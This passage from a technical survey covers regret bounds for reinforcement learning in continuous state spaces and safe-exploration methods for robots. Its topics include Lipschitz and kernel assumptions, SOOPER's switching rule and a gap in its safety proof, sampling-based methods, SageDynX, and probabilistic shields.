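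For finite MDPs with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable regret in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(H³SAK).

*Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that an algorithm called MVP achieves this for every K. But an agent can lose at most H per episode, so its regret is at most HK even if it learns nothing. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states its finite bound as the smaller of HK and a square root of this kind. The square root is smaller only when K exceeds HSA. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, that takes more than 4,000 episodes. With the same 10 steps, a grid of 10¹² cells and 10 actions, it takes more than 10¹⁴. With infinitely many states, the bound is always HK.

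Long and colleagues point out that the agent visits almost none of the state-action pairs. It has to infer the values of the rest from the pairs it has tried, which requires an assumption that a better proof could not remove. If the reward could be 1 at a single unknown action and 0 everywhere else, for example, no number of trials would be enough to find that action.

### Lipschitz MDPs

The weakest assumption in common use is that similar state-action pairs have similar consequences. In a Lipschitz MDP,

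|r(s,a) − r(s′,a′)| ≤ L_r (|s − s′| + |a − a′|)

W(p(·|s,a), p(·|s′,a′)) ≤ L_p (|s − s′| + |a − a′|),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, as in the error bound for grids. The point robot's motion satisfies the second condition with L_p = 1.

Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, prove that every algorithm has, on some Lipschitz MDP, a regret of order at least

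L_p^{d(H−2)/(d+2)} · K^{(d+1)/(d+2)}.

Here d is the number of state dimensions plus the number of action dimensions, and total rewards are scaled to be of order 1.

The dependence on K already appears in a Lipschitz bandit, a problem with a single decision. The agent picks a point in a d-dimensional cube and receives f(z) plus noise, where f has Lipschitz constant L. Let f be flat except for one cone of height Δ. The cone is about Δ/L wide, so it could be in any of roughly (L/Δ)^d places. Because of the noise, the agent needs about 1/Δ² trials to check each place. The search therefore takes

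K ≈ (L/Δ)^d · (1/Δ²) = L^d/Δ^{d+2}

episodes, nearly all of which lose Δ. Solving for Δ gives an average regret of L^{d/(d+2)} K^{−1/(d+2)}. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of hidden cone in a lower bound for several agents.

Maran and colleagues bring in the horizon by embedding this bandit in an MDP whose dynamics magnify small differences. Their construction, with slightly adjusted constants, is as follows.

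1. States and actions each have d/2 coordinates between −1 and 1. The agent starts at the origin, and its first action a₁ becomes its next state.
2. The second action a₂ completes a point (a₁,a₂) in the d-dimensional cube. The first coordinate of the next state is g(a₁,a₂) plus noise, and the others are zero. The function g has Lipschitz constant L_p, but g and the noise are both tiny, at most L_p^{−(H−3)}/2.
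3. Each of the remaining H − 3 transitions multiplies the state by L_p, whatever the agent does.
4. The only reward is the first coordinate of the final state.

Every transition satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the final reward, as a function of the first two actions, has Lipschitz constant L_p^{H−2}. Substituting this for L in the bandit bound gives the theorem. If L_p is greater than 1, the regret grows exponentially with the horizon. For L_p = 2 and d = 4, each extra step multiplies the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by L_p^d = 16, so ten extra steps multiply it by about 10¹².

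Long and colleagues avoid this by assuming L_p < 1, so that a small difference between two states shrinks at every step under the same actions. The optimal value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1−L_p) for any horizon. The point robot narrowly fails this condition because it has L_p = 1, but its constant grows only in proportion to H. A pole balanced on its end fails the condition badly, since a small tilt grows until the pole falls.

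### The cost of dimension

Q-learning on a fixed net of points achieves the exponent (d+1)/(d+2), so the lower bound has the right order in K. The average regret falls like K^{−1/(d+2)}, so halving it takes 2^{d+2} times as many episodes. For a robot with two position coordinates and a two-dimensional action, d = 4 and the factor is 64, while for d = 20 it is about four million. In a finite MDP the average regret falls like K^{−1/2}, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

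A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles, seven velocities and seven torques, so d = 21. Even with d = 20, an agent that had reached some average regret after a thousand one-minute episodes would need about 8,000 years to halve it at this rate. Faster computers would shorten this only if the robot can train in simulation.

Long and colleagues instead estimate the transition kernel by averaging past transitions, giving closer ones more weight. For two state and two action dimensions, their regret bound is of order H^{7/6}K^{6/7}, compared with H^{5/2}K^{5/6} for Q-learning on a net. Their bound grows more slowly with the horizon H but faster with the number of episodes K. Under their bound, halving the average regret takes 128 times as many episodes.

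### Smoothness and local linearity

On a cube of width ε, a Lipschitz function can differ from a constant by order ε. A function with ν bounded derivatives differs from a suitable polynomial by only about ε^ν, so the cubes can be larger for the same accuracy, and the agent needs data from fewer of them. *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) uses this in an algorithm called CINDERELLA, which divides the state-action space into cubes and fits a separate polynomial to the action values in each. The fit is linear in the polynomial's coefficients, which is why the paper calls the property local linearity.

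Their main assumption is that the Bellman update turns every bounded function, however jagged, into one with ν bounded derivatives. This also removes the exponential dependence on the horizon. In a Lipschitz MDP, the value function can become steeper with every step, but here each update limits its steepness, however steep it was before. Gaussian noise has this effect for the point robot, provided that the reward is smooth too. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a drop is not smooth, but the probability of landing in the drop on the next step is, and a designer could use that probability as the cost instead. Noise-free motion violates the assumption because the update preserves jumps in the next value function.

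CINDERELLA's regret is of order

K^{(ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)},

times factors that are polynomial in H. At ν = 2 the exponent equals the Lipschitz one, so the only gain is in the horizon. As ν grows, it approaches ½. A further term, H^{(2ν+2d)/ν}, doesn't grow with K, but for H = 100, d = 4 and ν = 2 it is already 10¹². The learner must know the features and the partition in advance, and the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

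Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find the exact exponent under a stronger assumption. A kernel measures the similarity of two state-action pairs and defines a norm, which is larger for functions that are larger or vary more abruptly. The reward and the density of each next state, as functions of the state-action pair, must have norms below fixed bounds. With d_S state and d_A action dimensions, the best achievable regret is K to the power of the larger of

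(ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A) and (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S),

up to logarithms. This is lower than both exponents that Maran and colleagues had suggested as possible optimal rates for kernel models. The agent chooses its actions but not its next states. Since the next state has a bounded density, the agent seldom lands in any particular tiny region, so a spike hidden there costs little on average.

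With ν = 2, halving the average regret takes about 10 times as many episodes for two state and two action dimensions, and only 32 times as many for fourteen and six. Some of this improvement comes from the assumption becoming stricter as the total dimension d grows. At d = 20, ν = 2 requires derivatives up to order ν + d/2 = 12. The norm bound must also be at least as large as the density's highest value, which is about 260 million for fourteen state variables that each have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The regret bound for Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm is polynomial in the norm bound. The learner must know the kernel and the norm bounds. A wall that stops the robot violates the assumption because the robot then has a positive probability of ending exactly at the wall, which a density can't represent, but CINDERELLA's assumption allows such a wall.

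### Linear features, eluder dimension and linear dynamics

Three other assumptions restore the √K rate for every d.

In a linear MDP, the transition kernel has the form p(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) μᵢ(s′), and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features φᵢ. The learner knows the features but not the μᵢ or the weights. Long and colleagues cite a regret of order m√(H³K) for m features. The name is misleading because an MDP with linear dynamics need not be a linear MDP. The point robot with Gaussian noise has linear dynamics but is not a linear MDP for any finite m, because shifting a bell curve to different positions gives infinitely many linearly independent curves.

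Such a robot can be approximately linear in many features. In their paper on smooth MDPs, Maran and colleagues tested Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal to one another, on two small control problems with five random seeds each. An agent using Legendre polynomials up to degree three soon learned a good policy, while one using ordinary polynomials of the same degree had learned little after 500 episodes.

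Eluder dimension also applies to nonlinear models. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which every new pair could still surprise a learner who knows the function's approximate values at all the earlier ones. For functions on a finite set, it is at most the number of points in the set. For linear functions from p features to n outputs it is about np, and for quadratic functions of p features it is about p². *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) proves an expected regret of order √(d_K d_E T) after T steps, where d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K is another measure of the size of the function class. The algorithm samples an MDP from its posterior distribution at the start of each episode and follows the optimal policy for that MDP. The designer must supply the function class and a prior distribution over it.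 The bound also requires similar next-state distributions to have similar future values.

A drop with an edge at an unknown position has infinite eluder dimension. If a robot has found solid ground at ½, ¼ and ⅛ metre, it still cannot tell whether there is ground at 1/16, and the same uncertainty remains after each further halving. This makes the bound useless. A binary search would soon locate the edge, but on average half of its trials would be falls.

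A learner that knows the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic does not need to know the coefficients in advance. For an n-dimensional system of this kind with bounded states, Osband and Van Roy's bound on regret over T time steps is proportional to n²√T. Systems with obstacles, cliffs or motors that reach their limits violate the assumption of linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

The table gives the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to halve the average regret. It assumes ν = 2 where smoothness matters. For the Sobolev kernel, d = 4 means two state dimensions and two action dimensions, and d = 20 means fourteen state dimensions and six action dimensions.

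| Assumption | Factor, d = 4 | Factor, d = 20 | What the learner must know | A system that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 64 | 4.2 million | Lipschitz constants | A robot that cannot get up after a fall |
| Local linearity | 64 | 4.2 million | Features and partition | Noise-free motion |
| Sobolev kernel | 10 | 32 | Kernel and norm bounds | A robot that a wall stops |
| Linear features | 4 | 4 | Features | The point robot with Gaussian noise |
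| Bounded eluder dimension | 4 | 4 | Function class | A drop at an unknown position |
| Linear dynamics, quadratic cost | 4 | 4 | The form of the system | Any obstacle |

The robot in the first row violates the Lipschitz condition because it can move freely just before the edge but cannot move just beyond it. Even the most general assumption in the table therefore excludes the standard example of an irreversible accident.

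### Faster learning in stable problems

Even √K can be too pessimistic. Suppose a robot chooses one action a with reward −(a − a⋆)², and its estimate of this reward has an extra term εa. The estimated peak is then off by ε/2, and the robot loses ε²/4, which is 0.0025 for ε = 0.1. If the robot instead had two actions and its estimate of each one's value could be off by 0.1, it might choose an action that is worse than the other by as much as 0.2. Continuous actions make learning easier here because the reward is flat near its peak.

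Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, extend this argument to MDPs. Their theorem needs two kinds of stability near the optimum:

- Bellman stability: an error in the estimated values at one step causes at most a proportional error at the step before.
- Occupancy stability: a small error in the estimated values changes the policy in such a way that the distribution of later states changes at most in proportion.

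Let the Bellman residual be the amount by which the estimated values fail to satisfy the optimality equation. The estimated policy π̂ loses at most

Σₕ (E_{π⋆} − E_{π̂}) [ Bellman residual at step h ],

where the expectations are over the states and actions that the two policies visit. Standard proofs get rid of one expectation by making the estimates deliberately too low, for learning from a fixed dataset, or too high, for learning by exploration. What remains is of the order of the residual, ε. Duan and Wainwright keep both expectations. Under occupancy stability, the two policies visit states with frequencies that differ by order ε, so the difference between the expectations is of order ε².

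With n samples, ε typically falls like 1/√n, so the loss falls like 1/n. Ignoring constants, a loss of 0.01 takes about 100 samples instead of 10,000. In online learning, regret grows like log K instead of √K. The known √K lower bounds remain valid because their hard instances violate occupancy stability, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in policy leads to quite different states.

Duan and Wainwright tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They learned policies from datasets of about 36,000 to 442,000 samples, with 80 trials at each size. On the larger datasets, the loss fell as a power of the number of samples n, with an exponent between −1.08 and −0.91 (95% confidence interval). This is clearly faster than n^{−1/2}. They used well-chosen features, so the experiment doesn't show how fast an agent would learn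 if it had to find its own.

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, show what the fast rate depends on. If the estimated action values have an error of order n^{−1/2}, the best guaranteed loss is, up to a logarithm in a borderline case, of order n to the power

−min{ p/(2(p−q)), (m+1)/(2m) }.

Here p describes how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from the best one, with p = 2 for a quadratic peak. The exponent q describes how smoothly the estimation error varies with the action, from 0 for a jagged error to 1 for a Lipschitz one. A larger m allows more visits to states where the peak is nearly flat. With p = 2 and m = 1, the loss falls like 1/n if q = 1, but only like n^{−1/2} if q = 0, because a jagged error can create a false peak far from the true one.

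The fast rates apply only once the estimate is close to the truth. With m features, Duan and Wainwright's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset holds only if the sample size is at least of order m²H³, and their online scheme starts with a phase of pure exploration. If the reward is a spike hidden in a high-dimensional space, the whole search for the spike happens in that phase, so the Lipschitz lower bound still applies.

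### Low regret and safety

Regret measures only expected reward, so an agent can have low regret and still fail often. If each collision reduces the reward by 1 and nothing else affects it, a regret of K^{5/6}, the Lipschitz rate for d = 4, allows 100,000 collisions in a million episodes, and a regret of √K allows 1,000. Reducing the collision rate from one in ten episodes to one in ten thousand takes 10¹⁸ times as many episodes at the Lipschitz rate, a million times as many at the √K rate, and a thousand times as many if the loss falls as 1/n.

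Many algorithms with low regret are optimistic: they overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried. This makes them explore efficiently, but it also leads the robot to places whose dangers it does not yet know. Duan and Wainwright show that stable problems need no optimism once the estimate is good, but the robot must still explore until then.

States that the agent rarely visits hardly affect its average regret. If a policy enters some region in one episode out of a million and always crashes there, this adds only a millionth of a crash per episode to its regret. The mild dependence on the state dimension in Hu and Simchi-Levi's result relies on the same effect.

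Stability is also least plausible where small errors are dangerous. If a robot's best path runs along the edge of a drop and there is no noise, an error of a millimetre can make it fall and leave it on the floor for the rest of the episode. The episodic setting understates this harm, because a robot that falls in one episode is back at a starting state in the next. A real robot may break in its first fall and have no later episodes in which to make up the loss.

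## Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown

A robot that must stay out of danger while it learns has to know that an action is safe before trying it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a method for a robot that knows where each action leads but not how dangerous each state is. The robot starts with a small set of states known to be safe, measures the danger there, and adds more states to the set as the measurements arrive.

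Suppose a rover moves between cells one metre apart and tips over where the ground is steeper than 30°. The steepness changes by at most 5° per metre. If measurements show that cell 3 has a slope of at most 22°, then cell 4 has a slope of at most 27° and is a candidate for the safe set. Cell 5 could be as steep as 32°, so it is excluded for now. Cell 4 is added to the safe set only if the rover can drive there and back through safe cells. If it lies below a ledge that the rover can drop down but not climb, it is excluded even if it is flat.

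*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to random transitions with known probabilities. In the discrete version, the algorithm keeps a candidate state only if some action has a positive probability of bringing the robot closer to the safe set and zero probability of taking it outside the candidates. Removing one state can leave others without such an action, so the algorithm repeats the check until it removes no more states.

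The method enumerates states when it extends the danger bounds to new states, when it looks for a way back, and when it looks for a way there. Each search takes at most as many rounds as there are states, which gives no limit in a continuous space.

The argument that the robot will return also depends on having finitely many states. The chance of getting back within some fixed number of steps then has a positive minimum, so a robot that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability one. With infinitely many states, there may be no such minimum. If the robot drifts so that its chance of returning is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the next, then 1/16 and so on, it has a 58% chance of never returning. Gaussian noise causes a further problem. It can carry the robot any distance, so every action has some chance of taking it outside a bounded set of candidates.

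The continuous version of Safe Stochastic Explorer therefore drops the return requirement, so the robot can get stuck. The method uses a Gaussian process model of the danger to test any position a planner proposes, instead of listing safe states. The test accounts for where the noise might put the robot. A real robot also passes through the points between steps, so Shinde and colleagues lower the danger limit by half the step length times the Lipschitz constant. For the rover, this lowers the limit from 30° to 27.5°.

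In simulation, the discrete version crossed a grid of 6,561 positions without breaking the limit in all 80 runs, although each move had only a 35% chance of going as intended. An earlier method that ignores the noise broke the limit in 65% of runs. The continuous version reached its goal in 70% of 425 runs and broke the limit in 6.8%, while the earlier method reached the goal in 42% and broke the limit in 50%. The discrete and continuous experiments used different noise, so they don't show how much less safe the continuous version is. Shinde and colleagues attribute the continuous version's failures mainly to poorly chosen parameters of the Gaussian process.

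### From a grid to a set of plausible models

When the dynamics are unknown, a robot cannot reliably predict where an action leads. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues addressed this with a Lyapunov function v(x), a kind of energy that falls whenever the controller is working. If v falls everywhere in the region v ≤ 1, a robot that starts in the region never leaves it.

One can check this with a learned model by testing the worst plausible next state at each point of a grid and using a Lipschitz constant to bound the change in v between points. Suppose v falls by at least 0.3 at a grid point, and the change in v has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Then v falls by at least 0.2 everywhere within 0.05 of that point. Covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes 20 such points, but covering a six-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes 64 million. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe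 Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that the 2017 method needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, needs no grid. It learns in episodes and aims to keep the expected discounted cost of every episode within the budget d. Four assumptions take the place of enumeration:

1. The next state is f(s,a) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², where f is unknown.
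2. The dynamics f, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz, with known constants.
3. Each component of f has a kernel norm of at most B, and B is known. This norm, which also appeared in the regret bounds for Sobolev kernels, is larger for functions that vary more abruptly.
4. The engineer has a prior policy that meets the budget under every model considered plausible at the start. In addition, its expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best policy in every state.

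The prior policy may come from a simulator or recorded data. It can be slow and overcautious, since learning is meant to improve on it.

From the data of all earlier episodes, a Gaussian process model predicts a mean μₙ(s,a) and an uncertainty σₙ(s,a) for the next state. The set of plausible models in episode n contains every function f̃ with

|f̃(s,a) − μₙ(s,a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s,a) for all s and a,

that also satisfied this condition in earlier episodes. The multiplier βₙ consists of B plus a term that grows with the information in the data. If the model predicts a position of 2 metres with an uncertainty of 1 centimetre, and βₙ = 3, the true position before noise lies between 1.97 and 2.03 metres. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics belong to the set in every episode. The statement covers infinitely many state-action pairs at once, so nobody has to check them one by one.

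### When to switch to the prior policy

During an episode, SOOPER follows its learned policy for as long as the prior policy could still take over within the budget. To be safe under every plausible model, it would need the highest expected cost that any of them gives, which is too hard to compute. It uses an upper bound instead:

Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ,aₜ)‖ ) ],

where the run starts with action a in state s, then follows the prior policy, and moves according to the mean prediction μₙ plus noise. The uncertainty penalty λ‖σₙ‖ compensates for errors in the mean.

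At step t, with discounted cost C already incurred, SOOPER carries out the learned policy's action a only if

C + γᵗ Q(s,a) < d.

Otherwise it switches to the prior policy. The formula in the theorem repeats this test at every step, but the proof requires the prior policy to stay in control until the episode ends.

Suppose a car is approaching a tyre at step 10, with γ = 0.9, a budget of 5, and a discounted cost of 3 so far. Since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, the test works out as follows.

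| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Penalty | Q | 3 + 0.349 Q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at a distance | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.81 | Carry out |
| Pass close by | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 5.27 | Switch |
| Pass close by, after more data | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.74 | Carry out |

The set of safe policies thus grows with the data, much as the rover's set of safe cells does.

Discounting shrinks late costs, so the test is less strict late in a run. If the car has used 4.9 of its budget of 5 by step 50, it can have an accident with a cost of 1 at every later step and still pass the test, unless the penalty is large.

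The value of λ that the proof requires is also very large:

λ = C̄ · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √n) β/σ,

where n is the number of state dimensions and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost and a bound on the kernel. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.9, n = 4, β = 3 and σ = 0.1, this gives λ = 810. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds 8.1 to Q, when the highest possible real cost is 10. Less noise makes λ larger still. The proof turns an error in the predicted position into a difference in probabilities, and a given error changes a narrow bell curve more than a wide one. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

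### A gap in the safety proof

Wendl and colleagues state in their safety theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. But the rule doesn't ensure this when outcomes are random, even if the model is perfect.

Suppose a robot earns a high reward by walking along an edge, with a 10% chance of falling at each step. After a fall it incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. The prior policy stays away from the edge. With γ = 0.9, a fall at the next step would cost 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the risk of one more step is worth 0.9. Let the budget be 1. As long as the robot hasn't fallen, it has incurred no cost, so every step along the edge passes the test. Its expected cost over the whole run is

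0.9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 4.7,

nearly five times the budget. (A fall that the robot cannot recover from breaks the Lipschitz assumption if the edge is sharp, but a steep, continuous edge gives almost the same numbers.)

The proof wrongly treats the time of the switch as fixed in advance, when it actually depends on the noise. A robot that has been lucky can risk its whole budget again, while an unlucky one has already exceeded it.

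A possible fix is to deduct risk from the robot's budget, not only harm. Each action would use up the amount by which it raises the expected cost above that of the prior policy, whether or not anything bad happens. On average, these deductions plus the prior policy's expected cost equal the true expected cost. In the example, the first step along the edge uses 0.9 of the budget and a second would use another 0.81, so the robot would switch after one step. With an imperfect model, the deductions would have to be upper bounds.

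The original rule is sound if nothing is random, because the predicted and actual costs are then equal. It is also a reasonable heuristic when the noise is small compared with the distance to danger.

### Learning in a simulation that ends at the switch

SOOPER trains its policy on simulated runs of the learned model, where collisions do no harm. A simulated run ends when the test would trigger the switch, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point on. If this estimate is 6 and another route that never triggers the switch earns 8, the agent learns to take the other route. The training problem no longer includes the budget, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it without the multiplier that can oscillate in primal-dual methods.

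The agent also receives a bonus proportional to σₙ. Without this bonus, learning could stall, because the best policy may look unsafe until the agent has collected data in regions that seem unrewarding.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that keeps strictly within the budget, is of order

Γ^{7/2} √N,

where Γ is the most information that about N log N measurements can provide about the dynamics. The average regret tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^{1/7}, which requires very smooth dynamics.

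The theorem also relies on the second half of the fourth assumption. A prior policy trained to drive slowly from the start line may be very bad at recovering a car that is already skidding. If the prior policy is worse at this than the best policy, SOOPER converges only to the best of the policies it can safely interrupt.

### Benchmark and hardware results

In practice, SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same dynamics separately, and uses the spread of their predictions as σₙ. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot from Safety Gym, a suite of navigation tasks with hazards. They trained each prior policy in a simulation with altered physics, such as a different pole length or friction, and then let SOOPER learn in the original simulation. With five random seeds per task,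 its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met the budget.

Some of their other tests show which parts matter:

- When the simulated runs did not end at the switch, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks.
- On a navigation task with a smaller goal, agents that started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but braked in emergencies was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.
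- Random disturbances of up to 0.25 on actions between −1 and 1 did not push the cost over the budget, although the theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.

SOOPER also learned to swing up a pole from camera images, using features from an image network trained beforehand.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little cost and the budget allows some contact. Five runs are also weak evidence about reliability, because even if 45% of all training runs violated the budget, there would be a 5% chance that none of these five did.

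### Safety under many sampled models

ActSafe (Yarden As and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the expected cost within a budget under all plausible models. It explores without regard to reward before optimising for it, so its guarantee on reward covers the final policy but not the exploration phase, when the robot may perform arbitrarily badly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search for the worst plausible model is generally intractable, and that the heuristics used in practice lose the guarantee.

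Vignola and colleagues' own method draws M random models from the Gaussian process before training and trims them as data arrive. In each episode, it considers policies that meet a slightly reduced budget under all M models and visit states uncertain enough to be informative, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It avoids the problem with SOOPER's switching rule because it evaluates the expected cost of the whole policy in advance. Exploration ends when no safe policy visits sufficiently uncertain states. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

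The safety proof needs at least one of the M models to be within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. For a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from the process, with its mean subtracted, stays within ζ of zero. With n = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, and even with φ as low as 3, M is about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

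Using Gaussian processes, they tested the method on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The method never exceeded the budget in five seeds per task, while a version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, the full method also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe. With a neural ensemble in place of the Gaussian process, the method improved a race car's policy over three training runs without exceeding the budget.

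### A single run without resets

SOOPER, ActSafe and the sampling-based method all limit an expected cost and rely on resets between episodes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves state-wise safety for a robot that learns in one continuous run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never breaks a constraint. The proof assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound, which excludes Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the robot starts in a known safe set where, under every plausible model, it can stay forever and get from any state to any other.

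The SageDynX algorithm uses model predictive control, so it plans a few steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. Every plan must keep the robot safe and bring it back to the safe set under all plausible models, and must pass through a state with high uncertainty under at least one of them. If the robot misses that state because the model is wrong, the deviation from the plan is also informative. The robot seldom has to complete the return, because it can usually switch to a new plan that also leads back. It goes back to the safe set only if it finds no informative state within reach, or once exploration ends.

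This argument works only if the robot plans to reach uncertainty above a threshold, which grows exponentially with the planning horizon if the dynamics magnify differences. Suppose the Lipschitz constants are 1 for the motion and 0.2 for the uncertainty, and the robot plans 20 steps ahead. With noise of up to 1 centimetre, the threshold is at least 37 centimetres. Under the guarantee, exploration can then stop while the model is still quite inaccurate.

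Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples. For a very smooth (squared exponential) kernel and n state dimensions, any algorithm needs at least on the order of ε⁻²(ln 1/ε)^{n/2} samples, while SageDynX needs at most about ε⁻²(ln 1/ε)^{2n}. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 100 in the lower bound and about 90 million in the upper bound, although they describe the two bounds as close.

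In simulations of a drone with six state variables and a car with four, SageDynX had about a tenth as much regret as a method that first explored and then optimised. Planning for the car took about 32 milliseconds per step. The implementation checks a finite sample of plausible models, so it too depends on the sample being good enough.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee claimed | Largest test |
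|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Known constants, Gaussian noise, safe prior policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode, low regret | Walking humanoid (simulated), race car |
| ActSafe | Known constants, initially safe policies | Expected cost within budget, good final policy | Pole on a cart, in Vignola and colleagues' comparison |
| Sampling-based safe RL | Known norm bound, Gaussian noise, policy safe with a margin | Expected cost within budget, good final policy | Race car with 45 inputs |
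| Safe Stochastic Explorer, discrete | Known transitions, Lipschitz danger, initial safe set | State-wise safety with high probability, and a way back | 6,561 grid positions |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, continuous | Known Gaussian transitions, smooth danger, initial safe set | Approximate state-wise safety, no guaranteed way back | Robot arm pushing several objects |
| SageDynX | Known constants, bounded noise, safe set | State-wise safety with high probability, without resets | Drone with six state variables (simulated) |

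### When the constants are wrong

All these methods depend on numbers that engineers rarely know. If B is too small, the set of plausible models may exclude the true dynamics. As with the patch of ice and the interval MDP, the mistake may not show up in the data.

Shinde and colleagues reply that accuracy is not essential, because cautious values keep the robot safe while reducing performance. This is true, but the loss of performance can be prohibitive. Both βₙ and SOOPER's penalty grow with B. In the SageDynX example, doubling the uncertainty's Lipschitz constant to 0.4 raises the threshold from 37 centimetres to more than 8 metres. With a threshold that high, the robot might never find a safe plan that counts as informative.

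Neural ensembles lack the error bounds that the proofs need, which must contain the true dynamics at every state and action simultaneously. A theorem provides such bounds for Gaussian processes, given the right B, and Prajapat and colleagues note that their method works with any statistical model that has a comparable bound. No such theorem exists for ensembles. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake where there are no data, so their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

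Wendl and colleagues answer that engineers can calibrate a network after training by comparing its predictions with held-out data and widening its prediction intervals until, say, 99% of them contain the true outcome. They also report that their ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in the experiments. But calibration makes the intervals reliable only on average, over situations like those in the data. If 1% of the test data come from ice and the intervals fail only there, the network still meets the 99% target. Exploration makes this problem worse because it is meant to take the robot to places the data don't cover.

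The experiments are therefore better evidence for the neural versions than the theorems are, but they cover only a few systems. A shield, which checks each action before the robot carries it out, adds protection only if it doesn't rely on the same learned model.

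## Checking and correcting actions before they are taken

A shield checks each action a policy proposes against a safety rule before the action reaches the motors. It passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. The policy can be any neural network, because the safety argument depends only on the rule. An engineer can compute the rule in advance if the MDP is finite and its transition probabilities are known.

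### Shields for finite MDPs

Let m(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The risk of an action is

risk(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) m(s′),

which is the probability of an accident if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute this number for every state-action pair before training starts. Their tool then masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold δ, so that the learner cannot choose them. If no action in a state passes, the tool allows only the least risky ones.

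In the three-cell world from the first section, a robot at the edge of the drop has a risk of 1 if it steps left, 0.2 if it holds and 0 if it steps right. With a threshold of δ = 0.1, it may only step right. With δ = 0.25, it may also hold, and if it holds for ten steps in a row, it has an 89% chance of falling. This can happen because the threshold limits the risk of taking one action and then acting cautiously, but doesn't require the robot to act cautiously afterwards.

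Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole run instead. They add a safety level q to each state, which is the accident probability the agent may still use up. A run starts with q = p, the designer's limit. Along with each action, the agent chooses a level for every possible next state, subject to two rules:

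- The level of s′ must be at least β(s′), a computed upper bound on m(s′).
- The average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed q.

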